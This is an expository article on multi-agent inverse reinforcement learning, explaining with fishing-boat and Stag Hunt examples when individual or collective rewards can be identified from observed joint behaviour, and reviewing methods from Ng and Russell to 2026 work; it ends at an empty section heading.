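# Multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning and the identifiability of collective objectives

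## Inferring goals from behaviour, for one agent and for many

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function that an agent's observed behaviour maximises, exactly or approximately. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward and searches for good behaviour. Multi-agent IRL extends this to several agents who interact, such as drivers at a junction or firms in a market, and usually assumes that their joint behaviour is an equilibrium. It also raises the question of whether a separate goal for each agent explains the behaviour, or a single goal belonging to the group.

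Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem of inferring goals from behaviour to the engineer Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an optimal control policy reveals the cost function behind it. Economists took up a version in the 1970s, to recover people's utility functions from their choices. It is possible to imitate an agent in a familiar setting without knowing its reward, but predicting what the agent will do once the setting changes is harder, because its old policy may not suit the new setting.

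### One agent

The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s and picks an action a. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state s', and a reward function R(s,a) gives the agent's reward for that step. The agent discounts future rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as one now. Its policy π(a|s) is the probability that it picks action a in state s.

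Suppose a fisher works a lake that is either full or depleted. Each season she either restrains her catch or overfishes. Overfishing brings a larger catch now but makes the lake more likely to be depleted next season. An observer knows how the lake responds to fishing, sees what she does in each state, and wants to infer her reward.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the inverse problem its standard form: find all the rewards for which the observed policy is optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their answer for rewards that depend on the state alone, so that R is a list with one number per state. The policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

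(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here P_a is the matrix of transition probabilities under action a, P_π is the corresponding matrix under the policy π, and (I − γP_π)⁻¹R lists the long-run value of each state to an agent that follows π. The inequality requires π to lead to states worth at least as much as those that any other action leads to.

The all-zero reward, R = 0, passes all of these tests. It makes every action equally good, so it fits the fisher's behaviour and would fit the opposite behaviour just as well. Ng and Russell called this surplus of fitting rewards degeneracy. They proposed picking the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from the alternatives, but this is a convention for choosing a reward and gives no evidence that the choice is right.

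Other researchers keep every reward that fits the observed behaviour, called the feasible reward set, and study how far data can shrink it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) intersects the feasible sets from several imperfect demonstrators. Adding demonstrators never enlarges the intersection, but it always contains a constant reward.

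A reward is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions fix it uniquely, up to differences declared harmless. It is partially identified if they only narrow it down to a set. Researchers must choose which differences to count as harmless, and Amin and Singh give a good rule, under which two rewards are equivalent if they lead to the same optimal behaviour in every environment. The state rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) are equivalent by this rule because they differ only in their units and zero point. Other ambiguities arise because the agent was observed in too few environments, and more experiments can remove those. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) instead judge ambiguity by how the reward will be used, and treat it as harmless if all the remaining rewards give the same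 answer to the question at hand.

### What noise reveals, and what it leaves open

A perfectly optimal agent shows only which action is best. An agent that errs in a regular way shows by how much. The usual model gives the agent a bonus for variety: it maximises the discounted sum of R plus λ times the entropy of its policy, where entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions. Such an agent picks actions with probability

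π(a|s) = exp[(Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ], with Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γE[V(s')].

V(s) is the value of being in state s, and Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a there and acting optimally afterwards. Suppose that λ = 1 and that on a full lake the fisher restrains in 88% of seasons. The logarithm of the odds, 88 to 12, is about 2, so restraint is worth 2 units more to her than overfishing. The all-zero reward no longer fits, because under it she would choose each action half the time. (This relies on knowing λ. Doubling both λ and every reward leaves the policy as it was.)

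The 2 units still mix present and future. Taking logarithms in the formula for π and rearranging gives

R(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s')].

Cao and colleagues prove that for any policy that gives every action some probability, and for *any* function V of the state, this formula yields a reward under which the policy is optimal and V is its value function. This holds because V satisfies the agent's optimality equation when R is defined this way, and that equation has only one solution. Counting parameters gives the same result. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk entries and the policy supplies n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n free, one for each state. The fisher, for example, may gain 2 units from restraint itself and care nothing for next season's lake, or she may lose 1 unit now by holding back and gain 3 later.

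The freedom to choose V is a case of reward shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) studied in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* as a way to change a reward without changing the best policy. Suppose the fisher receives 10 for every season that begins with a full lake and is charged 9 in the season before. At γ = 0.9, the coming 10 is worth 9 today, so the two cancel and no policy gains on any other. The literature calls the shaping function a potential, a word that game theory uses for something else. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the limit to general state and action spaces, where data from one environment determine the reward only up to shaping, and not for actions the agent never takes.

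Observing the fisher in a second environment can distinguish the two explanations. Suppose she moves to a lake whose stock rises and falls regardless of how she fishes. If she likes restraint for itself, she still restrains herself in 88% of seasons. If she was protecting next season's catch, restraint now loses her 1 unit and gains her nothing, so she restrains herself in only 27% of seasons. Cao and colleagues prove more generally that two policies for the same reward determine it up to a constant if their environments differ enough in transitions or discount factors.

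*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a computable test for whether two environments are enough to identify the reward. Writing the formula for R once for each environment and setting the two expressions equal gives a system of nk linear equations in 2n unknowns, which are the entries of the two value functions. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the matrix of that system has rank 2n − 1.

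Rolland and colleagues also found a case in which adding environments never helps. If the agent can't influence part of the state, such as the weather, or the stock market for a small trader, then a reward for that part never affects its behaviour. Skalse and colleagues warn that if the reward may depend on the next state as well as on s and a, then a reward learned in one environment can imply almost anything wherever the transitions of another environment differ. The theorem about two environments therefore depends on the assumption that R(s,a) itself is the same in both. Observers also have to estimate policies and transitions from finite data, and when the equations are nearly redundant, small errors in these estimates become large errors in the reward.

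### Several agents

A Markov game extends the model to several agents who act at once. In *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025), each agent i picks its own action, the joint action **a** determines the probabilities of the next state, and each agent has its own reward Rⁱ(s,**a**), which may depend on what the others do. A reward profile lists one reward function for each agent. Because the best behaviour for one agent depends on how the others behave, "optimal" no longer has a single meaning, and an observer must assume a solution concept, a rule that links rewards to joint behaviour.

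Two boats, A and B, fish the lake for a single season, so the game has one state. Each entry gives A's catch and then B's, in tonnes.

| | B restrains | B overfishes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A overfishes | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. A boat catches one more tonne by overfishing, whatever the other boat does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to overfish.

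In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), agents choose better actions more often than worse ones, but not always, and each responds to the noisy behaviour of the others. In the most common form of QRE for a one-season game, each agent behaves like the fisher above, with its own entropy bonus. At λ = 1, each boat overfishes 73% of the time, and this figure approaches 100% as λ falls towards zero.

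The social optimum is the joint policy with the highest welfare, meaning the sum of the agents' rewards. In this example it is mutual restraint, which yields 6 tonnes in total. A joint policy is Pareto efficient if no agent can do better without another doing worse. Mutual restraint is Pareto efficient, and so are the two outcomes in which only one boat overfishes. When A gets 4 tonnes and B gets 0, any change that helps B reduces A's catch. Mutual overfishing is not Pareto efficient, because both boats would get 3 tonnes instead of 1 if they both restrained.

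The analysis so far takes the reward table as given. In the inverse problem, the observer sees what the boats do and must infer the table. Freihaut and Ramponi show that many reward profiles are consistent with a single observed equilibrium.

### What it can mean for a group to have a goal

Suppose that both boats restrain their fishing. Saying that the fleet therefore has a goal, such as a large total catch, involves three different claims.

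One possibility is that the agents have the same reward, so each skipper cares about the total catch. Sharing a reward doesn't guarantee that they maximise it. Suppose two skippers must meet to haul a net, and their total catch is 2 tonnes if both go north, 1 tonne if both go south, and nothing if they miss each other. If both are used to going south, neither gains by going north alone, so they are in a Nash equilibrium with half the catch they could have.

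Another claim is that the agents plan jointly, meaning that they choose among joint policies and can make joint deviations, in which several agents change course at once. Joint planners with the same reward would go north. But agents can plan together while wanting different things, as the parties to a negotiated contract do.

The third is that one controller chooses for all the agents. A fleet manager who radios orders to both boats has a collective reward, defined over joint actions, which the crews need not share. If the boats are remote-controlled, there may be no crews to have rewards. With a single controller, this is formally a single-agent problem, with joint actions in place of individual actions. Multi-agent IRL started from this assumption. Freihaut and Ramponi date its first version to 2010, when Natarajan and colleagues studied a centralised controller and did not consider competition.

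Two other explanations leave the goals with the individuals. The agents may have separate rewards and play an equilibrium in which restraint happens to benefit each of them. Or they may have separate rewards and strike a bargain. Each would rather overfish while the other holds back, but they agree on a Pareto efficient plan and have some means of enforcing it. A bargain is itself joint planning, so the behaviour can look just like that of a team. It differs from a team in why each party goes along, and so in what would make that party leave.

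The lake example shows how similar the explanations can be. A boat that limits its catch loses 1 tonne and leaves the other boat 3 tonnes better off, whatever the other boat does. We set λ = 1 throughout.

- If both skippers care about the total catch, restraint is worth 2 to each, and in the QRE each restrains 88% of the time.
- If a single noisy controller maximises the total catch, each boat again restrains 88% of the time, and the two choices are statistically independent, just as they are for separate skippers.
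- If each skipper cares only about his own catch but has a distaste for overfishing worth 3 tonnes, restraint is again worth 2 to him, and the figure is again 88%.

All four outcomes have the same probabilities under each hypothesis, so no number of seasons on this lake would distinguish the hypotheses. Changing the payoffs would distinguish some of them. If restraint left the other boat only 1 tonne better off, it would no longer raise the total, and skippers who care about the total would restrain half the time. Those with the distaste would still restrain 88% of the time. But the controller's boats would also restrain half the time, so the new payoffs would not distinguish one controller from two skippers with the same reward.

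*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) considers a practical case, in which an observer probes a set of radars and records their responses. It asks how the observer could detect that the radars are coordinating in a Pareto-optimal way, and then estimate the utility of each. A second lake was enough for the lone fisher, but with a group the observer can also vary the payoffs, who can talk to whom, which members are present, and what each of them knows. Which of these changes, if any, would let the observer distinguish a shared reward, joint planning and a single controller from one another, and from separate agents in equilibrium or in an efficient bargain?

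## How rewards are inferred from joint play

In most methods for inferring rewards from joint play, the observer chooses a solution concept, works out which rewards would make the observed behaviour satisfy it, and adds a rule for picking one of them, since there are usually many. The choice of solution concept tends to determine in advance whether the goal belongs to each agent or to the group.

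The observer could instead apply single-agent IRL to each agent in turn and treat the others as part of the environment. Lin, Adams and Beling (2018), in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games*, discuss when this is reasonable. In a large stock market, the moves of many traders mostly cancel out, so each trader can treat the rest as a random process. But in a market with a few dominant traders, which is how the paper describes cryptocurrency trading at the time, each has to anticipate the others' moves. *Comparison of Multi-agent and Single-agent Inverse Learning on a Simulated Soccer Example* (2014) similarly notes that single-agent IRL, when applied to football, assumes the other players are passive.

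### One payoff table, several inferred rewards

Suppose the two fishing boats restrain their catch every season. The observer knows how much fish each outcome brings, but not how the skippers feel about overfishing. Let each skipper's reward be his own catch in tonnes, minus d if he overfishes. He dislikes overfishing if d is positive and enjoys it if d is negative.

| | B restrains | B overfishes |
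| --- | --- | --- |
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 − d |
| A overfishes | 4 − d, 0 | 1 − d, 1 − d |

If the skippers are in a Nash equilibrium, neither gains by overfishing alone. This requires 3 ≥ 4 − d, so d is at least 1 and the skippers must dislike overfishing. If a central controller maximises their total welfare instead, the total of 6 must be at least 4 − d (one boat overfishes) and at least 2 − 2d (both do). Both hold when d is at least −2, so the skippers may even enjoy overfishing. A common choice of d is the value closest to zero, which is 1 under the Nash assumption and 0 under the controller.

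When behaviour is noisy, each assumption gives a unique answer, but the answers still differ. Suppose each boat independently restrains in 88% of seasons, with λ = 1. Separate skippers in a QRE restrain this often if overfishing bothers them as much as losing 3 tonnes (d = 3), whereas a noisy controller does so with no distaste for overfishing (d = 0).

Both estimates fit the data perfectly, but they lead to different predictions. If the boats lost radio contact and each skipper decided alone, skippers with d = 3 would still show restraint 88% of the time, while those with d = 0 would only 27% of the time.

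### Inequalities with a margin or a prior

Natarajan, Kunapuli and colleagues (2010), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that a central controller picks all the agents' actions so as to maximise a weighted sum of their rewards. They took Ng and Russell's inequality for a single agent, adapted it to an agent that maximises its average reward per step, and put the weighted sum θ in place of the single reward:

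(P₁ − P_a)(I − P₁)⁻¹θ ≥ 0, with θ = w₁θ₁ + … + w_Mθ_M.

P₁ is the transition matrix for the joint action that the controller chooses, P_a is the matrix for any other joint action, and θᵢ is agent i's reward, measured relative to its average. Only the sum of these rewards, θ, appears in the inequality, so it does not determine each agent's share.

The all-zero reward also passes this test. Natarajan and colleagues therefore looked for the reward that maximises the margin between the chosen action and the second-best one, minus a penalty for large rewards. Penalising the sum of the rewards' absolute values leaves most states with no reward, whereas penalising the sum of their squares spreads the reward over most states.

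Natarajan and colleagues tested the method on a simulated road network with traffic signals at four intersections. Each signal has four settings, and the traffic waiting for each setting is low, medium or high. That makes 81 states for one signal, but about 43 million for all four together. To avoid this, they gave the signals equal weights and solved for each one separately, using about 15,000 state-action pairs per signal. With more examples, the learned policy matched the demonstrated one in more states, until it began to diverge at about 8,000 examples. They attribute this to the learned policy becoming better than the demonstrated one.

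The experiment assumes a single controller but does not test that assumption. The demonstrations came from handwritten rules, with a separate list for each of the four signals. Four independent operators following those lists would have produced the same data, and once the problem is split into four, the calculation is the same whether there is one controller or four operators.

*Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Two-person Zero-sum Games* (Lin, Beling and Cogill, 2014) assumes that one player's gain is always the other's loss. This simplifies the inference because a single reward function then describes both players, and each player's value is the same in every equilibrium. The method starts from a prior, a probability distribution over possible rewards, and picks the most probable reward given the observed play.

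In general games, different equilibria can give the players different values, so the rewards alone do not determine how likely the observed play is. Lin and colleagues therefore used five more specific solution concepts for two players. One of them is based on a correlated equilibrium, in which a signal, such as a traffic light, recommends an action to each player and no player gains by ignoring the recommendation. The last column below applies each concept to the fishing table for boats that always restrain.

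| Solution concept | What the players' joint policy must satisfy | Values of d that fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperative strategy | It has the highest total value | −2 or more |
| Utilitarian Nash equilibrium | It has the highest total value of any Nash equilibrium | 1 or more |
| Utilitarian correlated equilibrium | It has the highest total value of any correlated equilibrium | 1 or more |
| Coordination equilibrium | It is a Nash equilibrium that gives each player its best possible outcome | 1 or more |
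| Adversarial equilibrium | It is a Nash equilibrium in which neither player loses if the other changes policy | None |

For the cooperative, coordination and adversarial equilibria, Lin and colleagues derived linear conditions on the rewards that hold exactly when the observed policies are the only equilibrium of that type. They then chose the most probable reward under a prior. They had no such conditions for the two utilitarian equilibria. For the correlated one, they required only that the observed policies form some correlated equilibrium. Among the rewards that met this requirement, they favoured large ones under which the observed total value comes close to a local version of the cooperative optimum. They treated the Nash case similarly.

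Lin and colleagues write that the observer must already know the solution concept, because it "cannot be inferred or observed" from the players' actions. This is true if the rewards could be anything, since the all-zero reward makes every joint policy an equilibrium. But the last row of the table shows that some knowledge of the rewards can be enough to rule out a concept. If A restrains and B switches to overfishing, A's catch falls from 3 tonnes to zero, so no value of d makes mutual restraint an adversarial equilibrium. The other four concepts remain possible, including a joint optimum and equilibria of separate agents.

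### Maximum entropy methods

Real agents make mistakes, so there may be no plausible reward for which their play is an exact equilibrium. *Computational Rationalization* (Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell, 2011) uses regret instead. An agent's regret is the amount it would have gained on average by following some rule for changing its behaviour, such as overfishing whenever it had in fact held back. The method looks for a distribution over joint actions that would give the agents no more regret than the observed play, for every reward in a given family. Many distributions meet this condition, so the method uses the one with maximum entropy, which assumes as little as possible beyond what the data imply. The calculation also produces an estimate of the reward.

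The observer needs little data to estimate regret. A longer version of *Computational Rationalization* (Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell, 2013) shows that, with T observations, the probability of underestimating any of the regrets by more than a fraction ε of the payoff scale is at most 2|Φ|exp(−2Tε²), where |Φ| is the number of deviations under consideration. For ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, about 415 observations are enough for 100 deviations, and about 645 are enough for 10,000.

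This method assumes that each agent acts on its own reward. It uses correlated equilibrium as its solution concept, so the agents may coordinate their actions closely even though each considers only its own deviations. Within this method, coordinated behaviour is therefore not evidence that the agents share a goal.

Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended maximum entropy inference to large games whose transition rules the observer doesn't know. Their method, MA-AIRL, became a standard baseline. It uses a new solution concept, the logistic stochastic best response equilibrium (LSBRE), which is the stable distribution that joint actions reach after many rounds of agents taking turns to revise their actions. At each turn, an agent looks at what the others are currently doing and, at λ = 1, picks an action with probability proportional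 to the exponential of its reward.

In a QRE, by contrast, agents know how the others tend to behave but not what they are doing now. The two skippers with the net share a reward of 2 for meeting in the north and 1 for meeting in the south. In the QRE, each goes north 80% of the time regardless of what the other does, so they miss each other in 31% of seasons. In the LSBRE, both go north in 61% of seasons, both go south in 22%, and they miss each other in 17%.

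The LSBRE probabilities in this example are proportional to exp(r), where r is the shared reward. A noisy central controller with the same reward would choose joint actions with the same probabilities. So in a one-season game, an observer who assumes an LSBRE can't distinguish agents with a shared reward from a single controller. Under a QRE, the two would differ visibly in how often the skippers miss each other.

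To fit the rewards, Yu and colleagues make each agent's observed action as probable as possible given what the others did, which avoids calculating the full joint distribution. In practice they train two models for each agent. One is a policy q that imitates the agent. The other is a discriminator, which estimates the probability that an action came from the real agent and not from the imitation:

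D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + q).

The discriminator learns f to tell the two apart, and the policy learns to make this difficult. If training succeeds, q approaches the agent's real policy and f approaches the advantage of each action, which is how much better the action is than the agent's usual behaviour in that state. Because f mixes present reward with future value, Yu and colleagues write it as g(s,a) + γh(s') − h(s) and take g as the reward. The h terms are meant to absorb reward shaping, which is also a problem in single-agent IRL.

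"Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tests its method, MA-AIRL, on three simulated tasks. In the first, three agents had to cover three landmarks. In the second, a speaker had to guide a listener to a landmark. The third was a competitive game in which an adversary tried to keep another agent away from its target. Agents that had learned from known rewards produced the demonstrations, which were 200 episodes of 50 steps each. In the first task, agents trained with MA-AIRL scored −47.5 on average, against −43.2 for the demonstrators and −52.8 for MA-GAIL, an earlier method that imitates behaviour without recovering a reward. In the competitive game, the correlation between inferred and true rewards averaged 0.69, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. MA-GAIL's closest equivalent to an inferred reward had a correlation of 0.45.

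Yu and colleagues report that MA-AIRL inferred highly correlated rewards for cooperating agents, even though they didn't specify which tasks were cooperative. The algorithm can therefore provide evidence about how the agents' rewards are related. But it always assigns each agent its own reward, so it would represent a single controller as several agents with the same goal.

### Regret minimisation and inverse dynamic games

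Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, turn the search for rewards into a contest between two imaginary players. The "stabilizer" picks the parameters θ of the agents' payoff functions uᵢ, and the "destabilizer" picks a deviation yᵢ for each agent from the observed joint policy x. The destabilizer tries to maximise the agents' total gain from deviating, and the stabilizer tries to minimise it:

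min over θ, max over y, of Σᵢ [uᵢ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ; θ) − uᵢ(x; θ)].

Here x₋ᵢ is the observed behaviour of everyone except i. The destabilizer can always achieve zero by changing nothing, and x is a Nash equilibrium exactly when it can't do better. For the boats that always restrain, each skipper gains 1 − d by overfishing, so the destabilizer's total gain is 2 when d = 0 and falls to zero once d reaches 1.

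If the stabilizer could choose any payoffs, it could set them all to zero. The observer therefore has to specify a family of payoff functions, as the fishing example does with d. Goktas and colleagues prove that if each agent's regret is convex in θ, standard gradient methods solve the problem in polynomial time, so the running time does not grow exponentially with the size of the game. They prove a similar guarantee for a large class of Markov games. None of the earlier Markov-game methods in their comparison had one.

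Goktas and colleagues also adapted the method to data that record only an aggregate result of the agents' behaviour. On data from Spanish electricity markets, it predicted prices better than ARIMA, a standard statistical forecasting method. Accurate forecasts don't show that the inferred payoffs are the real ones, and they point out that several equilibria can generate the same history. The method also assumes that each agent has its own goal, since each term in the formula is one agent's gain from deviating alone. To fit a collective reward, the destabilizer would have to pick a joint deviation and measure its effect on that single reward.

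Control engineers call this problem an inverse dynamic game and usually speak of costs instead of rewards. *Inverse Dynamic Games Based on Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Inga, Bischoff and colleagues, 2019) is unusual in applying one estimation principle under both cooperative and non-cooperative assumptions. In its main simulation, two players tilt the same beam to control a ball rolling along it. Each player's cost is a weighted sum of the squares of the ball's position and speed, the beam's angle and rate of turn, and the player's own effort.

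In the cooperative version, the players minimise the sum of their costs. In the non-cooperative version, they are in an open-loop Nash equilibrium, in which each player commits to a whole sequence of moves at the start. For each version, Inga and colleagues generated data and then estimated the weights under the same assumption. The table gives two of the five weights.

| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Total |
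| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ball position, true weights | 20 | 1 | 21 |
| Estimate from Nash play | 19.7 | 1.0 | 20.7 |
| Estimate from cooperative play | 10.1 | 10.1 | 20.2 |
| Beam angle, true weights | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Estimate from Nash play | 2.4 | 10.0 | 12.3 |
| Estimate from cooperative play | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

In Nash play, each player responds to his own costs, so what each one cares about can be inferred fairly well. Cooperative play depends only on the players' total cost, so the data don't reveal the true division between them, which was 20 to 1 for the ball's position. Inga and colleagues explain that the maximum entropy principle then divides the total evenly because it favours neither player.

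They also say that the estimated total resembles the true one. In their figures, this holds for the ball's position but not for the beam's angle, where the estimated weight is about a tenth of the true one. The estimated costs still reproduced the observed motion to within about 1% of its largest value, so one trajectory can be too little data to determine even the collective cost well.

Noise affected the cooperative estimates much less than the Nash ones. In the noisiest condition, the largest error in the reproduced controls was under 2% for cooperative play and 61% for open-loop Nash play. But Inga and colleagues never ran an estimator on data generated under a solution concept other than the one it assumed, so their results do not show whether a poor fit would reveal that the observer had chosen the wrong concept. They state that the observer must know the solution concept in advance.

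### Methods from 2026

MA-AIRL has to try out new policies in the environment as it learns. A biologist who has recordings of animals but no reliable simulator of them can't do this. *MA-UITD* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that needs only a fixed set of recordings and also handles continuous movement.

MA-UITD gives each agent i a belief about what the others will do in each state. The agent's reward for arriving in state s is Φ(s)·wᵢ, where Φ(s) is a list of the state's features and wᵢ gives the importance of each feature to that agent. To evaluate an action, the method adds up the features the agent can expect to encounter afterwards, discounting later ones and averaging over the agent's belief about what the others will do. Multiplying this expected total by wᵢ gives the action's value, and the agent picks actions with higher values more often.

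Training alternates between two steps. The first raises the values of the actions the agents took relative to other available actions. The second keeps the expected feature totals consistent over time, so that the total at one moment equals the features of the next state plus the discounted total from that state.

In this method, an assumption about what each agent believes about the others serves as the solution concept. If every agent correctly predicts the others' noisy policies, the model is a quantal response equilibrium (QRE). If each agent assumes that the others reason one step less deeply than it does, the same equations describe a model without equilibrium. For their experiments, Zhang and colleagues assumed that each agent's belief matches the others' actual behavior.

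In a task where two agents must cover two landmarks, the inferred rewards had a correlation of 0.94 with the true ones, compared with 0.64 for MA-AIRL. The two agents shared a reward, and the method inferred nearly identical rewards for them. For this task, the researchers restricted the reward features to the distances between agents and landmarks and between the agents themselves, though they gave the competing methods the same information. For an adversary in a pushing game with continuous movement, the correlation was only 0.34.

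Zhang and colleagues then applied the method to five pairs of mice. A pair received a reward only if both animals went to the same zone, and over time one mouse in each pair became the leader and the other the follower. The researchers allowed each animal's inferred reward to depend on its own position, its partner's position and the distance between them. The leader's inferred reward depended mainly on its own position, and the follower's on being close to the leader. At short distances, followers valued closeness more than leaders did (p = 0.026).

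With five pairs and a test at a single distance, this is modest evidence of a difference between the roles. It also doesn't show what the follower wants. A mouse that cares only about the food has a good reason to stay close to a partner who knows where to go, because neither gets any food alone. In principle, the method should count such indirect benefits as future value, not reward, but it can do so only through the features the researchers allow, and none of these directly represents the food. Zhang and colleagues claim only that the inferred rewards are compatible with the behaviour. The method also gives each animal its own reward, so it doesn't test whether a single reward for the pair would fit as well.

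*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an observer that takes part in the interaction. This "learner" interacts with an "expert" whose reward it doesn't know, as when a vehicle meets a pedestrian at a junction. The paper's algorithm, BISIRL, has two nested loops. The inner loop looks for the expert reward that makes the observed interactions most probable. The outer loop adjusts the learner's side of the model so that its behaviour earns more of its own reward, and this new behaviour produces new data for the inner loop.

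In four simulated environments, the returns under BISIRL were within about 5% of those under a method that knew both true rewards. Mao and colleagues also tested a method that assumes the learner and the expert have the same reward. In a robot navigation task where their rewards differ, the learner's return was −54.2 under that method and −21.1 under BISIRL. In a StarCraft battle where they share a reward, both methods scored about 18.9. Wrongly assuming a shared reward can therefore noticeably lower the learner's return. But when the reward is shared, a method that allows for separate rewards may do just as well, so one could not tell from the scores alone that it is shared.

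BISIRL infers the expert's reward, but the researcher decides who counts as an agent. In one environment, a game of deception, two cooperating agents try to reach a target without revealing to an adversary which landmark it is. Mao and colleagues model the two cooperating agents as a single learner with one reward, and the adversary as the expert.

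## Why many sets of individual rewards fit the same equilibrium

Each of these methods returns one reward profile, but many others usually fit the same behaviour equally well. Some also arise in the single-agent case, such as the all-zero reward and rewards that differ only by shaping. Interaction adds many more, because an agent's reward may depend on what everyone does, while its behaviour shows only how it responds to what the others actually do.

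### What a pure equilibrium leaves open

Freihaut and Ramponi first consider an observer who sees a single Nash equilibrium. The feasible reward set then contains every reward profile under which no agent gains by changing only its own policy. Suppose the equilibrium is pure, meaning that each agent always takes the same action in a given state. Checking the equilibrium then involves only the payoffs an agent can reach by deviating while the others' actions stay fixed.

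An equilibrium constrains only a small share of each agent's rewards. Three agents with five actions each have 5³ = 125 joint actions, so each agent's reward has 125 entries per state. With the other two agents' actions fixed, an agent can reach only five of these entries. The equilibrium requires the observed action to be at least as good as the other four, counting future rewards. The remaining 120 entries can take any value, because the other agents keep to their equilibrium actions in every state. For ten agents with two actions each, the equilibrium constrains only 2 of each agent's 1,024 entries per state.

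The rewards that fit a pure equilibrium are those of the form

Rⁱ(s,**a**) = Vⁱ(s) − γE[Vⁱ(s')] − Gⁱ(s,**a**).

Here Vⁱ can be any function of the state, and Gⁱ is the amount by which a joint action is worse for agent i than the equilibrium. Gⁱ is zero for the equilibrium action and zero or more when i deviates alone. When anyone else deviates, it can be any number, positive or negative. (The appendix to Freihaut and Ramponi gives a formula in which Gⁱ is zero whenever another agent deviates. That would fix the 120 free entries and would exclude the examples they give next, so it describes only part of the feasible set.)

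Freihaut and Ramponi take their examples from the Stag Hunt, a game where two hunters each choose between stag and hare. Each gets A if both hunt stag and D if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the one who hunts stag gets C and the one who hunts hare gets B. Suppose the observer sees both hunt stag. This is an equilibrium whenever A is at least B, so the observation doesn't constrain C or D. The first row below is a typical Stag Hunt, and the other two are tables that Freihaut and Ramponi give as equally compatible with the observation. Each entry lists hunter 1's payoff and then hunter 2's.

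| Game | Both stag | Only 1 hunts stag | Only 2 hunts stag | Both hare | Pure equilibria |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stag Hunt | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | Both stag; both hare |
| Stag always better | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, −1 | Both stag |
| Anti-coordination | 2, 2 | −1, 2 | 2, −1 | −10, −10 | Both stag; either one alone hunts stag |

In the original game, the hunters need to match each other. In the second game, a hunter prefers stag whatever his partner does, so the hunters don't need to coordinate. In the third game, the main danger is that both hunt hare, and it is enough for one of them to hunt stag.

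The third game depends on a tie, since a hunter whose partner hunts stag gets 2 either way. An observer who required the observed action to be strictly better than the alternatives would exclude the third game, but the second has no tie and would still fit. In larger games, strict inequalities also allow new equilibria in which at least two agents act differently from what the observer saw.

Agents trained on the wrong reward profile can do badly in the real game, even if that profile fits the observed equilibrium. Freihaut and Ramponi construct a Markov game in which two agents each choose one of two actions in the first state. If their actions match, they move to a state that gives each of them a reward of 1 per step forever. If not, they move to a state that gives no reward. The observer sees one of the two matching equilibria. One reward profile that fits it also makes both mismatches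 equilibria. Agents trained on that profile may settle on a mismatch, and each would then receive 0 instead of 1 at every later step of the real game.

The Nash gap measures the loss as the most that any agent could gain by deviating alone. At γ = 0.9, the gap for a mismatch in this game is 11 or 12, of which 9 comes from later steps. More generally, the gap grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ).

Freihaut and Ramponi state this result for any algorithm that returns a feasible reward other than a constant. Their proof shows only that such an algorithm *might* return a bad reward, and the bad reward again depends on ties. They suggest looking for a reward that makes the observed equilibrium unique. That would avoid the mismatches, but in the Stag Hunt it would favour something like the second game, and the observer would wrongly conclude that the hunters could never settle on hare.

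Observing more equilibria can rule out more rewards. An observer who also saw the hunters settle on hare would learn that D is at least C, so all four payoffs would then be constrained. Freihaut and Ramponi therefore propose a second definition of the feasible set, which requires a reward to explain every equilibrium of the true game. They concede that this definition is hard to use, since computing even one equilibrium of a general game can be intractable. A group that has settled on one equilibrium may also never show the others.

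*Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues, is credited with first pointing out the limits of inferring rewards from a single equilibrium. The paper splits the multi-agent problem into one single-agent problem per agent, with everyone else's behaviour held fixed. This makes the inference easier to scale, but it also shows where information is lost, because each single-agent problem contains only the situations that the others' behaviour creates.

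An ambiguous reward can still be useful. In a simulated 3×3 grid where two agents walk to their goals, Freihaut and Ramponi started from a random reward and chose a nearby one in the feasible set that clearly separated the observed actions from the alternatives. They compared it with behaviour cloning, which copies the agents' actions without inferring rewards. With few samples, cloning did better in the original grid. When they put an obstacle in the middle, the cloned policy left one agent unable to reach its goal, while agents trained on the inferred reward adapted. The environment was simple, though, and the obstacle changed the agents' routes more than how they had to coordinate.

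### What noisy behaviour reveals

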